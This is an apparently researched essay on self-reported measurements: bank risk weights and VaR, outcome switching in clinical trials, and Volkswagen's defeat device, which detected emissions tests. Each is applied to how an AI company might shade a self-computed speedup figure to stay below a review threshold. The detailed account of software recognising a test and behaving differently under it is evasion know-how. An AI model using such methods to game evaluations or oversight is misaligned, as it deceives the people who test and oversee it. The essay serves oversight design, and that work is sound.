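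Banks with less capital reported lower PDs, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point less in their Tier 1 ratio (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets). The widest gaps in PD between low- and high-capital banks were around one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by a third.

The pattern held when Plosser and Santos followed the same bank over time. This counts against the explanation that banks with little capital are simply bolder, and so sincerely more optimistic, because a bank's temperament presumably doesn't change with its capital ratio from one quarter to the next. The link was even stronger for new loans that a bank had itself arranged. Banks have less freedom to pick and choose among these loans, so it is less likely that the pattern arose because banks with little capital lent only where they were unusually confident.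 The link was also stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

Unlike the German study, this one did not compare the PDs with later defaults, so it shows that banks disagreed but not which were right. When the sample is limited to US banks, one of its two measures of capital strength is no longer statistically significant. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found large differences among nine big US banks' PDs for loans they shared, but only a few of the banks were consistently high or low, so much of the disagreement may be noise.

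The two main studies also conflict on one point. In Germany the understatement was worst for safe borrowers, and the German study's explanation is that a small cut in a low PD saves the most capital. In the United States the link with capital was strongest for risky borrowers, and the US study's explanation is that a high PD needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Both explanations follow from the shape of the formula. Since shading could explain either result, this part of the evidence gives it little support. The comparisons within one borrower are much more convincing.

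### Innocent reasons for a low risk weight

Regulators expected and wanted risk weights to fall somewhat under the IRB approach, as a reward for banks that invested in better risk management, so a fall alone is not evidence of shading. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010 and found that the ratio of risk-weighted to total assets fell by 0.029 after IRB approval, from an average of 0.515. That was enough to raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without new capital.

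They considered four explanations. Banks might have moved into safer assets. The old weights might have been too high, and the new models corrected them. The models might have contained unintentional errors. Or banks might have chosen their assumptions to lower their capital requirements.

Safer assets could account for some of the fall. The effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the types of loans each bank held, but few banks published that breakdown, so the sample shrank to 148 annual observations. The fall remained among weakly capitalised banks. It was also larger in countries where supervisors had many IRB banks to watch and smaller where external audits were strict, which is difficult to explain if the models were merely wrong. Reported risk generally rose before a bank failed, as it should, but it did not rise at banks using their own models, and it fell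 at those that also had little capital.

Honest differences explain much of the variation in banks' risk weights. In 2013 the Basel Committee estimated that up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights for credit came from real differences in what the banks owned. It also gave 32 banks the same hypothetical loans to rate. Most of the resulting capital ratios would have been within one percentage point of a 10% benchmark, but some would have been as much as two points away.

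Even the remaining quarter of the variation isn't all shading, since national rules and banks' records differ. Basel II let a bank base its PDs on as little as five years of data. A bank whose five years were all good would produce low estimates in good faith, and analysts have almost no evidence for estimating the PD of a big company that has never defaulted.

But short data histories should lead some banks to overestimate risk and others to underestimate it, unless something selects for low estimates. A bank can make that selection without adjusting any numbers. If it has ten plausible models and sends the supervisor the three with the lowest average probabilities of default, each may be sound individually, but the bank will still hold too little capital against the portfolio. Nobody involved has to think of this as shading the numbers, and a supervisor who sees only three models cannot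 detect it.

### Models that face a test every day

Banks also use their own models for trading risk, where the evidence is available sooner. The usual measure is value at risk (VaR), a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. If a bank's one-day VaR at that level is $100 million, it should lose more than $100 million on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception.

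Regulators count the exceptions and apply a traffic-light rule that the Basel Committee introduced in 1996. Under the original rule, a bank's capital for trading risk was a multiple of its VaR, and the multiple depended on the number of exceptions in the past year.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiple of VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
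| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00, and the supervisor presumes the model is faulty |

The penalties can cancel the gain from understating risk. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that reports a VaR 20% too low should have about eight exceptions a year, which raises the multiple to 3.75. Since 80% of 3.75 is 3.00, the bank needs the same capital as if it had been honest. But a bank that understates its VaR by 10% should expect only four or five exceptions, so it has a roughly even chance of staying in the green zone and keeping the whole saving. The saving also comes immediately, while the penalty comes only after the exceptions have accumulated. Honest banks can be penalized too, because with 2.5 exceptions expected, about one accurate model in nine will land outside the green zone in any given year by chance.

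VaR is tested so often that researchers can look for underreporting in a single bank's record. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that after a bank's equity fell, its trading losses exceeded its reported VaR substantially more often in the next quarter. In a 2014 draft, they reported three times as many of these exceptions after a one-standard-deviation fall in equity, but that figure is not in the published version's abstract. Underreporting was more frequent at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain.

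The last of those findings is ambiguous, because periods of strain are also when markets jump and even models built honestly fail. The paper therefore used a point in the Basel rules where the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly, and the results there also suggested that the saving in capital was a cause of underreporting.

Banks may also offset higher risk in one area by reporting lower risk in another. *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting* found that banks reported lower risk weights on their loans when their trading books were riskier, especially if they were short of capital. Checking only one number can therefore miss underreporting in another.

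### JPMorgan changes its model

The best-documented change of method came at JPMorgan and involved a limit the bank had set for itself. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built up an enormous position in credit derivatives. In a 2013 report, a US Senate subcommittee reconstructed what happened.

In January 2012 the office exceeded its own VaR limit and helped push the whole bank over its $125 million limit. JPMorgan temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million. At the end of the month it approved a new VaR model for the office, and the office's reported VaR dropped overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The position had not become safer, and the traders went on to enlarge it.

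Staff had been working on the new model since 2011 and had a respectable argument for it, which was that they thought the old one exaggerated the risk. But the breach created pressure to approve the replacement quickly. JPMorgan's own investigation later found that the model ran on spreadsheets that someone had to update by hand, and that one calculation divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. The error was apparently honest, but it survived in part because it produced an answer that people wanted.

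Outsiders learned of the change in May, when JPMorgan revealed the first $2 billion of losses. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that chief executive Jamie Dimon disclosed then that the office had used a new method for the first quarter. The bank went back to the old model, which raised the office's average VaR for the quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses eventually passed $6 billion.

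A VaR can also fall for reasons that are easier to see, such as the two GlobalCapital mentions: switching from 99% to 95% confidence and choosing a different historical period. On a bell curve, the change in confidence level alone lowers VaR by 29%. Banks generally disclose these choices, so a careful reader can allow for them. But JPMorgan's April results gave the new figure without mentioning the new model, and the number looked continuous with the old series.

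### Floors and inspections

Regulators responded to the doubts about internal models by limiting how much a bank can gain from them. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms stopped banks from using the advanced approach for loans to large companies, whose defaults are too rare to model well, and set minimum values, called input floors, for the estimates banks still make. The floor on PDs for companies rose from 0.03% to 0.05%. That would have changed little in Germany, where the average PD in the safest group was already above the new floor, at 0.06%, and the real default rate was nearly nine times as high.

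The output floor is blunter. A bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give, whatever the bank's models produce. The floor applies to the bank as a whole, but its effect is easiest to see if a bank held only loans like the one in the example. The reforms also cut the standard LGD for companies to 40%, so the risk weight is now about 82%, or 62% with the PD halved. Without a floor, halving the PD would lower the capital required on 100 million of loans from 6.56 million to 4.95 million. With the floor, capital cannot go below 5.8 million (8% of 72.5 million), so the bank keeps a little under half of the reduction.

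An output floor therefore limits how much a bank can gain by shading its estimates, but doesn't remove the gain entirely. It also makes a bank whose loans really are that safe hold the same 5.8 million, so the bank has less reason to seek out safe borrowers, which was the original complaint about Basel I.

In 2026 the full floor is not yet in force in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States. The EU's floor began at 50% in 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. At 55% it would not affect the bank in the example. Until the end of 2032, an EU bank calculating its floor may also give a company without a credit rating a weight of 65% instead of 100%, provided the bank's own estimate of the company's PD is no higher than 0.5%. The floor is meant to limit the effect of banks' estimates, but it therefore depends partly on one of them, with a sharp threshold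 at 0.5%.

Britain's version starts in January 2027 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. In the United States, rules from 2013 require the largest banks to calculate their capital ratios with both their own models and the standardised approach, and the lower ratio must meet the minimum. That amounts to a floor of about 100%, so a bank gains nothing by understating a PD when the standardised ratio is the lower one. In 2023 US regulators proposed ending the use of internal models for credit risk, but they never adopted that version.

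The European Central Bank (ECB) inspected the models instead. Between 2016 and 2021 it carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,800 shortcomings. Its corrections raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it examined. That increase is only a rough guide to how far banks had shaded their figures, because supervisors add a margin when they find weak data and seldom reduce a requirement that seems too high. The ECB concluded that banks could go on using their models once they had fixed the problems. It needed five years and the legal power to enter the banks and see everything to reach that conclusion.

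### A speedup from the company's own method

The nearest AI equivalent to a risk weight is a progress multiple that a company calculates with a method it designed. The company has more freedom than a bank, because Basel fixed the formula and left only the inputs to banks. Anthropic chooses both what goes into the AECI, its internal index of AI capabilities, and how to turn the index into a rate of progress. Estimates of the multiple differ widely across specifications.

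A single assumption can decide whether the figure reaches a threshold. In the Cobb-Douglas model from earlier, using the numbers in Anthropic's example, a 9x uplift doubles overall progress if labour's weight is 0.5. If the weight is 0.4, the same uplift multiplies progress by only 1.7. No one can observe the weight directly, and economists could defend either value.

A bank's PD can eventually be checked against actual defaults, but no one can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI, so a biased estimate could go uncorrected for years. If a company gave outsiders its benchmark results, they could compare several estimates made from the same data, as researchers did with shared loans. JPMorgan's case suggests also watching for a new method introduced soon after an unwelcome result. Running the old method alongside the new one would show how much of the change came from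 the method.

Capital requirements rise smoothly with reported risk, so a bank gains a little from each small understatement of risk. An AI company with a speedup threshold of 2 has no such reason to report 1.4 as 1.2, but it has a strong reason to report 2.1 as 1.9. The bank studies are probably little help in predicting how the company would report a figure far from the threshold, and they may understate the temptation close to it.

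## Was the measure fixed before the results? The case of clinical trials

JPMorgan adopted a new risk model after the old one had produced an unwelcome result. Medical researchers have long worried about a similar problem in clinical trials, where a team might measure twenty outcomes and choose the main one afterwards. Their remedy is pre-specification, which means choosing the main outcome before seeing the results. Trials are a good test of this remedy because outsiders can often compare the written plan with the published paper.

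### Primary outcomes and the 5% convention

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, and compare the results. A trial of an antidepressant might record scores on several questionnaires at several dates, the share of patients who recover and the share who drop out. The primary outcome is the measure researchers choose in advance as the main test of the treatment. The other measures are secondary outcomes.

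Even a useless drug will do slightly better or worse than a placebo by luck. Researchers therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the actual one if the drug had no effect. By convention, they call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 5%. The cut-off is arbitrary, but a company that misses it on the primary outcome of a late-stage trial may not get approval to sell its drug. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) cites an estimate that companies spend about $1.4 billion per approved drug.

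Researchers set out their plan for a trial in a protocol, and since 2000 they have also been able to enter the main points in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry. Since 2005, many leading journals have considered a trial for publication only if the researchers registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. US law gives researchers in most drug trials 21 days after the start to register, and a year after they finish collecting the main data to post results. Neither the journals' rule nor the law requires a full analysis plan. Researchers can edit an entry at any time, but the registry keeps every earlier version.

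### Why switching outcomes works

Suppose a drug does nothing and the researchers measure ten independent outcomes. Each has a 95% chance of being non-significant, so all ten will be non-significant about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The other 40% of the time, at least one result will look significant.

The usual test counts differences in both directions, and half of these flukes would make the drug look harmful. The chance of at least one fluke in the drug's favour is about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome chosen in advance. A team that can pick its outcome after seeing the results is therefore about nine times as likely to make a useless drug look effective.

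Outcomes in real trials are correlated. Patients who sleep better also tend to feel less depressed, so chance can improve both measures at once. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1976) gives a similar example, in which researchers check the same growing set of data five times and publish as soon as they find a significant difference. A useless treatment then has about a 15% chance of appearing to work, compared with 23% for five independent tests. Overlap in the data reduces the risk of a false positive, but much of the increase from repeated testing remains.

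Researchers can change an outcome's definition without changing its name. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89, so data from the same patients gave strong evidence of an effect under one definition and none under another. The reanalysis did not show that the original team had chosen its definition to get its result.

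### Comparing the plan with the paper

Before public registries existed, outsiders seldom saw trial protocols. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 with the 122 articles that reported their results. In 62% of the trials, the investigators had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

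That figure counts every discrepancy, and some of the changes may have had good reasons. They also found that the odds of researchers fully reporting a measure of benefit were 2.4 times as high if the result was significant, which is harder to explain innocently. For example, if researchers fully reported half of their non-significant results, they would have fully reported about 71% of their significant ones. For measures of harm, the odds were 4.7 times as high.

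Chan and his co-authors also asked the researchers about unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 denied having any, despite clear evidence that they did. They may have been hiding the outcomes, forgotten them, or had a different idea of what counts as an outcome. A 2005 survey, *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, came closer to showing intent. Trial authors' most common reasons for leaving out measures of benefit included lack of space, lack of clinical importance and lack of statistical significance. Those who gave the last reason admitted that they left out a measure because of its result, though not that they meant to deceive anyone.

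Registries should have made outcome switching easy to catch. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals would correct it. The team took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and checked each against the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that requires researchers to report all their planned outcomes and declare any changes. The team counted a declared change as correct reporting.

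In 13 of the 67 trials, the researchers left out a planned primary outcome altogether. The papers also contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes. In total, 58 trials had some discrepancy, often in secondary outcomes, and the team sent the journal a correction letter about each of these trials.

| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
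|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 of 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes and published none of the letters. Its editors replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and the registry, a comparison that took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. They also said they had no space for every secondary outcome, but the journal's papers included nearly three undeclared new outcomes per trial. *JAMA*'s editors considered errors in a registry entry mainly the responsibility of the people who oversee registries. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification is "not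 an altar at which to worship" and that the original plan is sometimes wrong. They were right about that, but CONSORT already lets researchers change a plan as long as they report the change.

The COMPare team made no claims about motives. In a companion paper, it analysed replies from 20 groups of researchers whose trials it had criticised and found mistakes or other problems in nearly all the replies. Many of the researchers seem to have misunderstood the rules. One group argued that it had settled its outcomes before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. CONSORT still requires them to declare changes made after the trial began, but the defence has some merit, because it is hard to pick outcomes that favour a treatment before unblinding.

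Outcome switching is still common. In a November 2026 review, Prieto and colleagues found that published outcomes differ from planned ones in about a third of trials. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found a median of 31% for primary outcomes. The rate therefore seems to have changed little, although the studies cover different fields and use different methods.

The number of changes a reviewer finds depends on which version of the plan is the baseline. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) found that among 122 trials of COVID-19 drugs, the primary outcome changed in 71% between the first and last registry entries, but in only 7% between the last entry and the paper. Someone who checked the papers only against the latest entries would have missed most of the changes.

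*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest registry entries for 54 trials. In 26 of them, the trial's researchers had made a major change to a primary outcome, such as removing it or substantially redefining it. Researchers had made some substantive change in 51 trials, but disclosed one in the published paper for only three. Most of the edits came after they had finished collecting data for the primary outcome, when they could have known the results. But a late edit can record an earlier decision, and many edits only made a vague outcome more specific. Major changes were less common in industry-funded trials, which does not fit the simple explanation that profit drives switching.

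### What the regulator saw

Most of this evidence concerns journals and the doctors who read them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company can sell a drug, gets much more information. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, along with a protocol that specifies the analysis. The company later submits the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check its results.

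*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants to find out which results doctors had not seen.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

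Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The drugs' average effect also looked about a third larger in the published trials than in the full set.

In the 11 trials that the FDA had not judged positive but that looked positive in print, the planned primary outcome had not reached significance. The published papers presented another, positive result as if it were the main one, and nine of them left out the failed outcome entirely. None of the 38 positive trials became negative in print. This one-way pattern is strong evidence that results affected reporting, but we can't tell from it who was responsible. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them.

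The FDA could judge each trial by its original primary outcome, regardless of what was published. Much outcome switching is therefore aimed at journals and doctors, and it works far less well on a regulator that has both the protocol and the raw data. The FDA needs the protocol to know which analysis the company promised, and the data to run that analysis.

Journals have improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the study by examining 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Researchers published 47% of the negative trials in a way that agreed with the FDA, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the average effect halved.

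### Results before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

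In 12 of the later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If they could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate of 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. Researchers publish nearly all of the institute's large trials, and they used placebos about as often after 2000 as before. Many earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the condition of an artery, which a drug can usually change more easily than the number of deaths, but the drop remains without those trials. Among the listed trials that counted deaths or events such as strokes and heart attacks, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, and 1 of the 21 later ones did.

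The comparison still cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000, including changes in the supply of promising new heart drugs. Of the 25 later trials, 18 started before the registry opened, so researchers must have registered them partway through. We would expect the drop if registration had stopped outcome switching, but it does not show that any particular researcher had switched outcomes.

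If researchers manipulate disappointing results to make them statistically significant, there should be a spike in p-values just below the 5% threshold. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2019), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, examined 12,621 p-values for primary outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov and found no such spike. They had first removed Colgate-Palmolive's trials. The company had reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, which would have created a large spike, but they attributed this to a reporting mistake.

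The one irregularity was in phase III trials, the large trials on which approval mainly depends. The number of results from smaller companies jumped at the significance threshold, as if some near misses had disappeared. The share of significant results in company trials also rose from 46% in phase II, the smaller, earlier trials, to 71% in phase III. Misreporting could cause such a rise, but so could companies dropping drugs that do badly in phase II to save money. Adda and colleagues estimate that dropping these drugs accounts for about 85% of the rise at the ten largest companies but only 29% at the others. Smaller companies may have less reputation to lose, but the unexplained part of the rise does not prove that they misreported results.

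The absence of a spike also doesn't rule out selective reporting. A researcher who always reports the best of ten outcomes will get some p-values just above 5%, some just below and many far lower, with no spike at the threshold. A spike appears only if researchers behave differently on either side of the threshold, for example by looking for another outcome only when the planned one has failed.

Using newer data from the same registry, Decker and Ottaviani found a jump at 5% among trials registered after they had started, but none among trials registered on time. The difference remained when they compared trials by the same sponsor. This is some of the better evidence that registration itself helps, but sponsors chose when to register, so the more careful teams may have registered earlier.

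### Changing the plan honestly

Researchers often have good reasons to change a plan. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 publicly funded British trials and found 846 changes of method, including 190 to outcomes. The most common type was a clarification. The reasons for changes included advice from oversight committees, the COVID-19 pandemic, new clinical guidance and feedback from participating hospitals.

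To declare a change properly, researchers get approval for the amended protocol, update the registry and explain the change in the paper. Readers also need the date of the change, to tell whether anyone could have seen the results by then. Goldacre and colleagues, for example, added two outcomes at the end of their own study and told readers that these were not in the original protocol. Few teams are so thorough. Researchers in the British trials gave reasons for only 24% of their changes and updated the registry for only a third of their changes to outcomes.

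### Reporting the lowest of five speedup estimates

A drug company usually wants a result that clears a threshold, while an AI company that hopes to avoid a review wants one that stays below it, but choosing among analyses works equally well for either purpose.

Suppose the true progress multiple is 2.2 and the threshold is 2. A company runs five independent analyses, whose estimates scatter around 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each analysis has about a 75% chance of giving an estimate of 2 or above. If the company reports only the lowest of the five, its figure reaches 2 only when all five do, which happens about 23% of the time (0.7475 to the fifth power). The lowest estimate averages about 1.85, even though each analysis is sound and the company reports the result accurately.

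In practice, the analyses would draw on many of the same models and benchmark scores. This overlap makes the effect smaller, as it does with repeated looks at one trial. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of estimates.

| What the company reports | Chance of reaching 2, independent analyses | Chance of reaching 2, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One analysis chosen in advance | 75% | 75% |
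| The average of all five | 93% | 81% |
| The lowest of the five | 23% | 43% |

A company that chooses one analysis in advance will still miss a true multiple of 2.2 a quarter of the time, but it can no longer pick a lucky result. Averaging all five analyses is more accurate, because their errors partly cancel out.

Pre-specification would be harder to make work for an AI company than for a drug company. Nobody has results from a trial's patients before it starts, but a company estimating its speedup already has years of benchmark scores. The differences between specifications' estimates are also partly systematic, so if one has given low estimates, the company can commit to it in advance and expect another low figure. A plan would therefore help most if the company filed it before testing its next models and had to justify its choice of specification.

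Outsiders with both the plan and the underlying scores could redo the calculation, as the FDA does. They would also need to know about any change to the threshold, such as the two revisions Anthropic published in 2026, because a company can change the test as well as the analysis.

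## Does the test match real use? The case of Volkswagen

Fixing a measure in advance stops a firm from choosing a convenient one later, but it also tells the firm what it must do to pass. Carmakers have long known in detail how their cars would be tested. Volkswagen used that knowledge to write software that detected an emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the same cars emitted many times the legal limit on the road.

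### A public test and a costly engine

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model in the United States. It runs the emissions tests itself and submits the results, and the EPA repeats some of them in its own laboratory. In the European Union, a carmaker hires a technical firm to conduct or witness the tests, often at the carmaker's own site. Approval by one member country is valid throughout the EU.

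During a test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a speed prescribed for each second. The main American cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 11.04 miles with frequent stops and averages 21.2 miles per hour. Regulators publish the cycle so that anyone can repeat the test and every carmaker faces the same one. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that publishing the cycle also lets a carmaker program its cars to behave differently during the test.

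Volkswagen struggled to limit its diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs and help form smog. The American limit for these cars was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. Europe's limit for new diesel models in 2009 was about four times as high. Engineers had three main ways to reduce NOx, and each had a drawback that customers would notice.

| Method | How it works | Drawback |
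|---|---|---|
| Exhaust gas recirculation | Sends some exhaust back into the engine, which then forms less NOx | More soot, which fills the particulate filter |
| NOx trap | Stores NOx for 30 to 300 seconds, then needs a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clear it | Higher fuel consumption and more soot |
| Urea injection | Adds a urea solution (AdBlue) to the exhaust to break down NOx | A bigger tank and a smaller boot, or more frequent refills |

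The law required Volkswagen's particulate filter, which traps soot, to last 120,000 miles. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that it would last only 50,000 miles in normal use.

In 2006, Volkswagen managers in engine development realised that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new limits and attract enough American buyers. They had engineers write software to beat the test instead. Some of the engineers objected that autumn and took the matter to a more senior manager, who told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. Volkswagen later admitted all this in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice.

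### How the software recognised a test

Under American law, such software is a defeat device. This means any element of a car's design that makes the emissions controls less effective in normal driving, with exceptions such as designs needed to protect the vehicle from damage. Carmakers must describe and justify every device that adjusts the controls, but Volkswagen left this software out of its applications.

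The idea came from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. Contag and colleagues worked out the details by analysing the program in the engine control unit, a computer made by Bosch that manages fuel injection and most other engine functions. The test detector, which the documentation called the "acoustic condition", worked in four steps.

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide (−50°C to 140°C for the temperatures) that almost any start qualified, and the car began in test mode.
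2. The software then tracked how far the car had travelled and how long it had taken. For each official cycle it held two curves, which gave the shortest and longest distance that a car on that cycle could have covered by each moment. A car on FTP-75 covers about 5.8 kilometres in the first 505 seconds. If a car had gone 12 kilometres by then, the software ruled out FTP-75 for the rest of the trip.
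3. Once the car had strayed outside every pair of curves at least once, the software concluded that nobody was testing it and switched to road mode.
4. Road mode used different settings for fuel injection and exhaust recirculation. In the larger 3-litre engines, separate software also reduced the dose of AdBlue.

With this design, a car rarely risked failing a test, because it stayed in the low-emission test mode until its movements showed that it wasn't being tested. But the cars sometimes stayed in test mode on ordinary roads. Parts began to fail in customers' cars around 2012, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that too much time in test mode had put stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode when they detected a test.

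They also made the software check the steering wheel, which drivers don't turn during a dynamometer test. In the version that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second ruled out some of the test profiles. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update would improve the cars.

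A defeat device can be much simpler. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X's engine cleared its NOx trap less often after running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European test lasted about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, but with a timer, an engine can run cleaner during a test without detecting it.

### Three cars on the road in California

American regulators had seen this method before. General Motors had set its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 to change the fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which it never was during a test. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled a much larger case over about 1.3 million truck engines. The engines met the NOx limit on the official test but exceeded it during steady motorway driving, when they switched to a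 setting that saved fuel but emitted more NOx. The companies paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, or about $64 per engine, and agreed to spend far more on cleaner engines and other projects.

The truck settlement led to on-road emissions limits and to portable equipment for checking them. West Virginia University helped develop that equipment. But the limits covered heavy engines, and regulators kept certifying passenger cars on rollers.

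The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired the university to test diesel cars on American roads. European researchers had found that diesel cars there emitted several times the NOx limit outside the laboratory, and the ICCT wanted to see how cars built for the stricter American rules compared. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), from the university team, put the project's budget at about $69,000, roughly a third of what they had proposed.

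*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. The team fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system and drove it over five routes: a motorway into Los Angeles, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the official test at a California state laboratory.

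| Car | NOx control | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit | NOx on the official cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | NOx trap | 15 to 35 | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea injection | 5 to 20 | About 0.4 of the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea injection | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain road | Not tested |

The laboratory tests showed that the two Volkswagens were not broken, and the team had checked the portable equipment against the laboratory's instruments, so faulty cars or equipment were unlikely to explain the road results. The road tests also began with warm engines, while the official test includes a cold start, when a diesel emits more NOx. That difference should have made the road results lower, not higher. The team also drove the Passat about 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its NOx emissions averaged six times the limit, but met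 the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres per hour.

None of this proved that anyone had cheated. Urea systems work poorly when the exhaust is cool, as it often is in slow traffic, and hills put a heavy load on any engine. The report did not name the car models, and its conclusions applied only to the three vehicles tested. A road test can reveal a gap between laboratory results and normal use, but finding the cause takes further investigation.

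### Sixteen months of explanations

The California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator, spent more than a year asking Volkswagen about the gap. Volkswagen set up a task force to prepare its answers. According to the statement of facts, managers decided to conceal the software "while appearing to cooperate". In October 2014, employees told the regulator that driving patterns and technical issues explained the gap. The company already knew the real cause, but it also offered software and hardware fixes.

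The regulator asked more specific questions and ran more tests of its own. Its strongest tool was the power to withhold approval for new models. When American officials threatened to do this for the 2016 models, Volkswagen's managers approved a script for the next meeting that would conceal the defeat device. On August 19, 2015, an employee ignored the script and told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted to the device on September 3.

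The EPA issued a public notice of violation on September 18, 2015, sixteen months after the university's report. The notice covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service, put the number at nearly half a million cars, with emissions 10 to 40 times the standard. A second notice in November covered the 3-litre engines. Volkswagen denied that these contained forbidden software, but Audi conceded less than three weeks later that they did.

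### Penalties and trials

The final count was about 585,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen said that 11 million diesels worldwide used the software, as Scientific American reported in September 2015.

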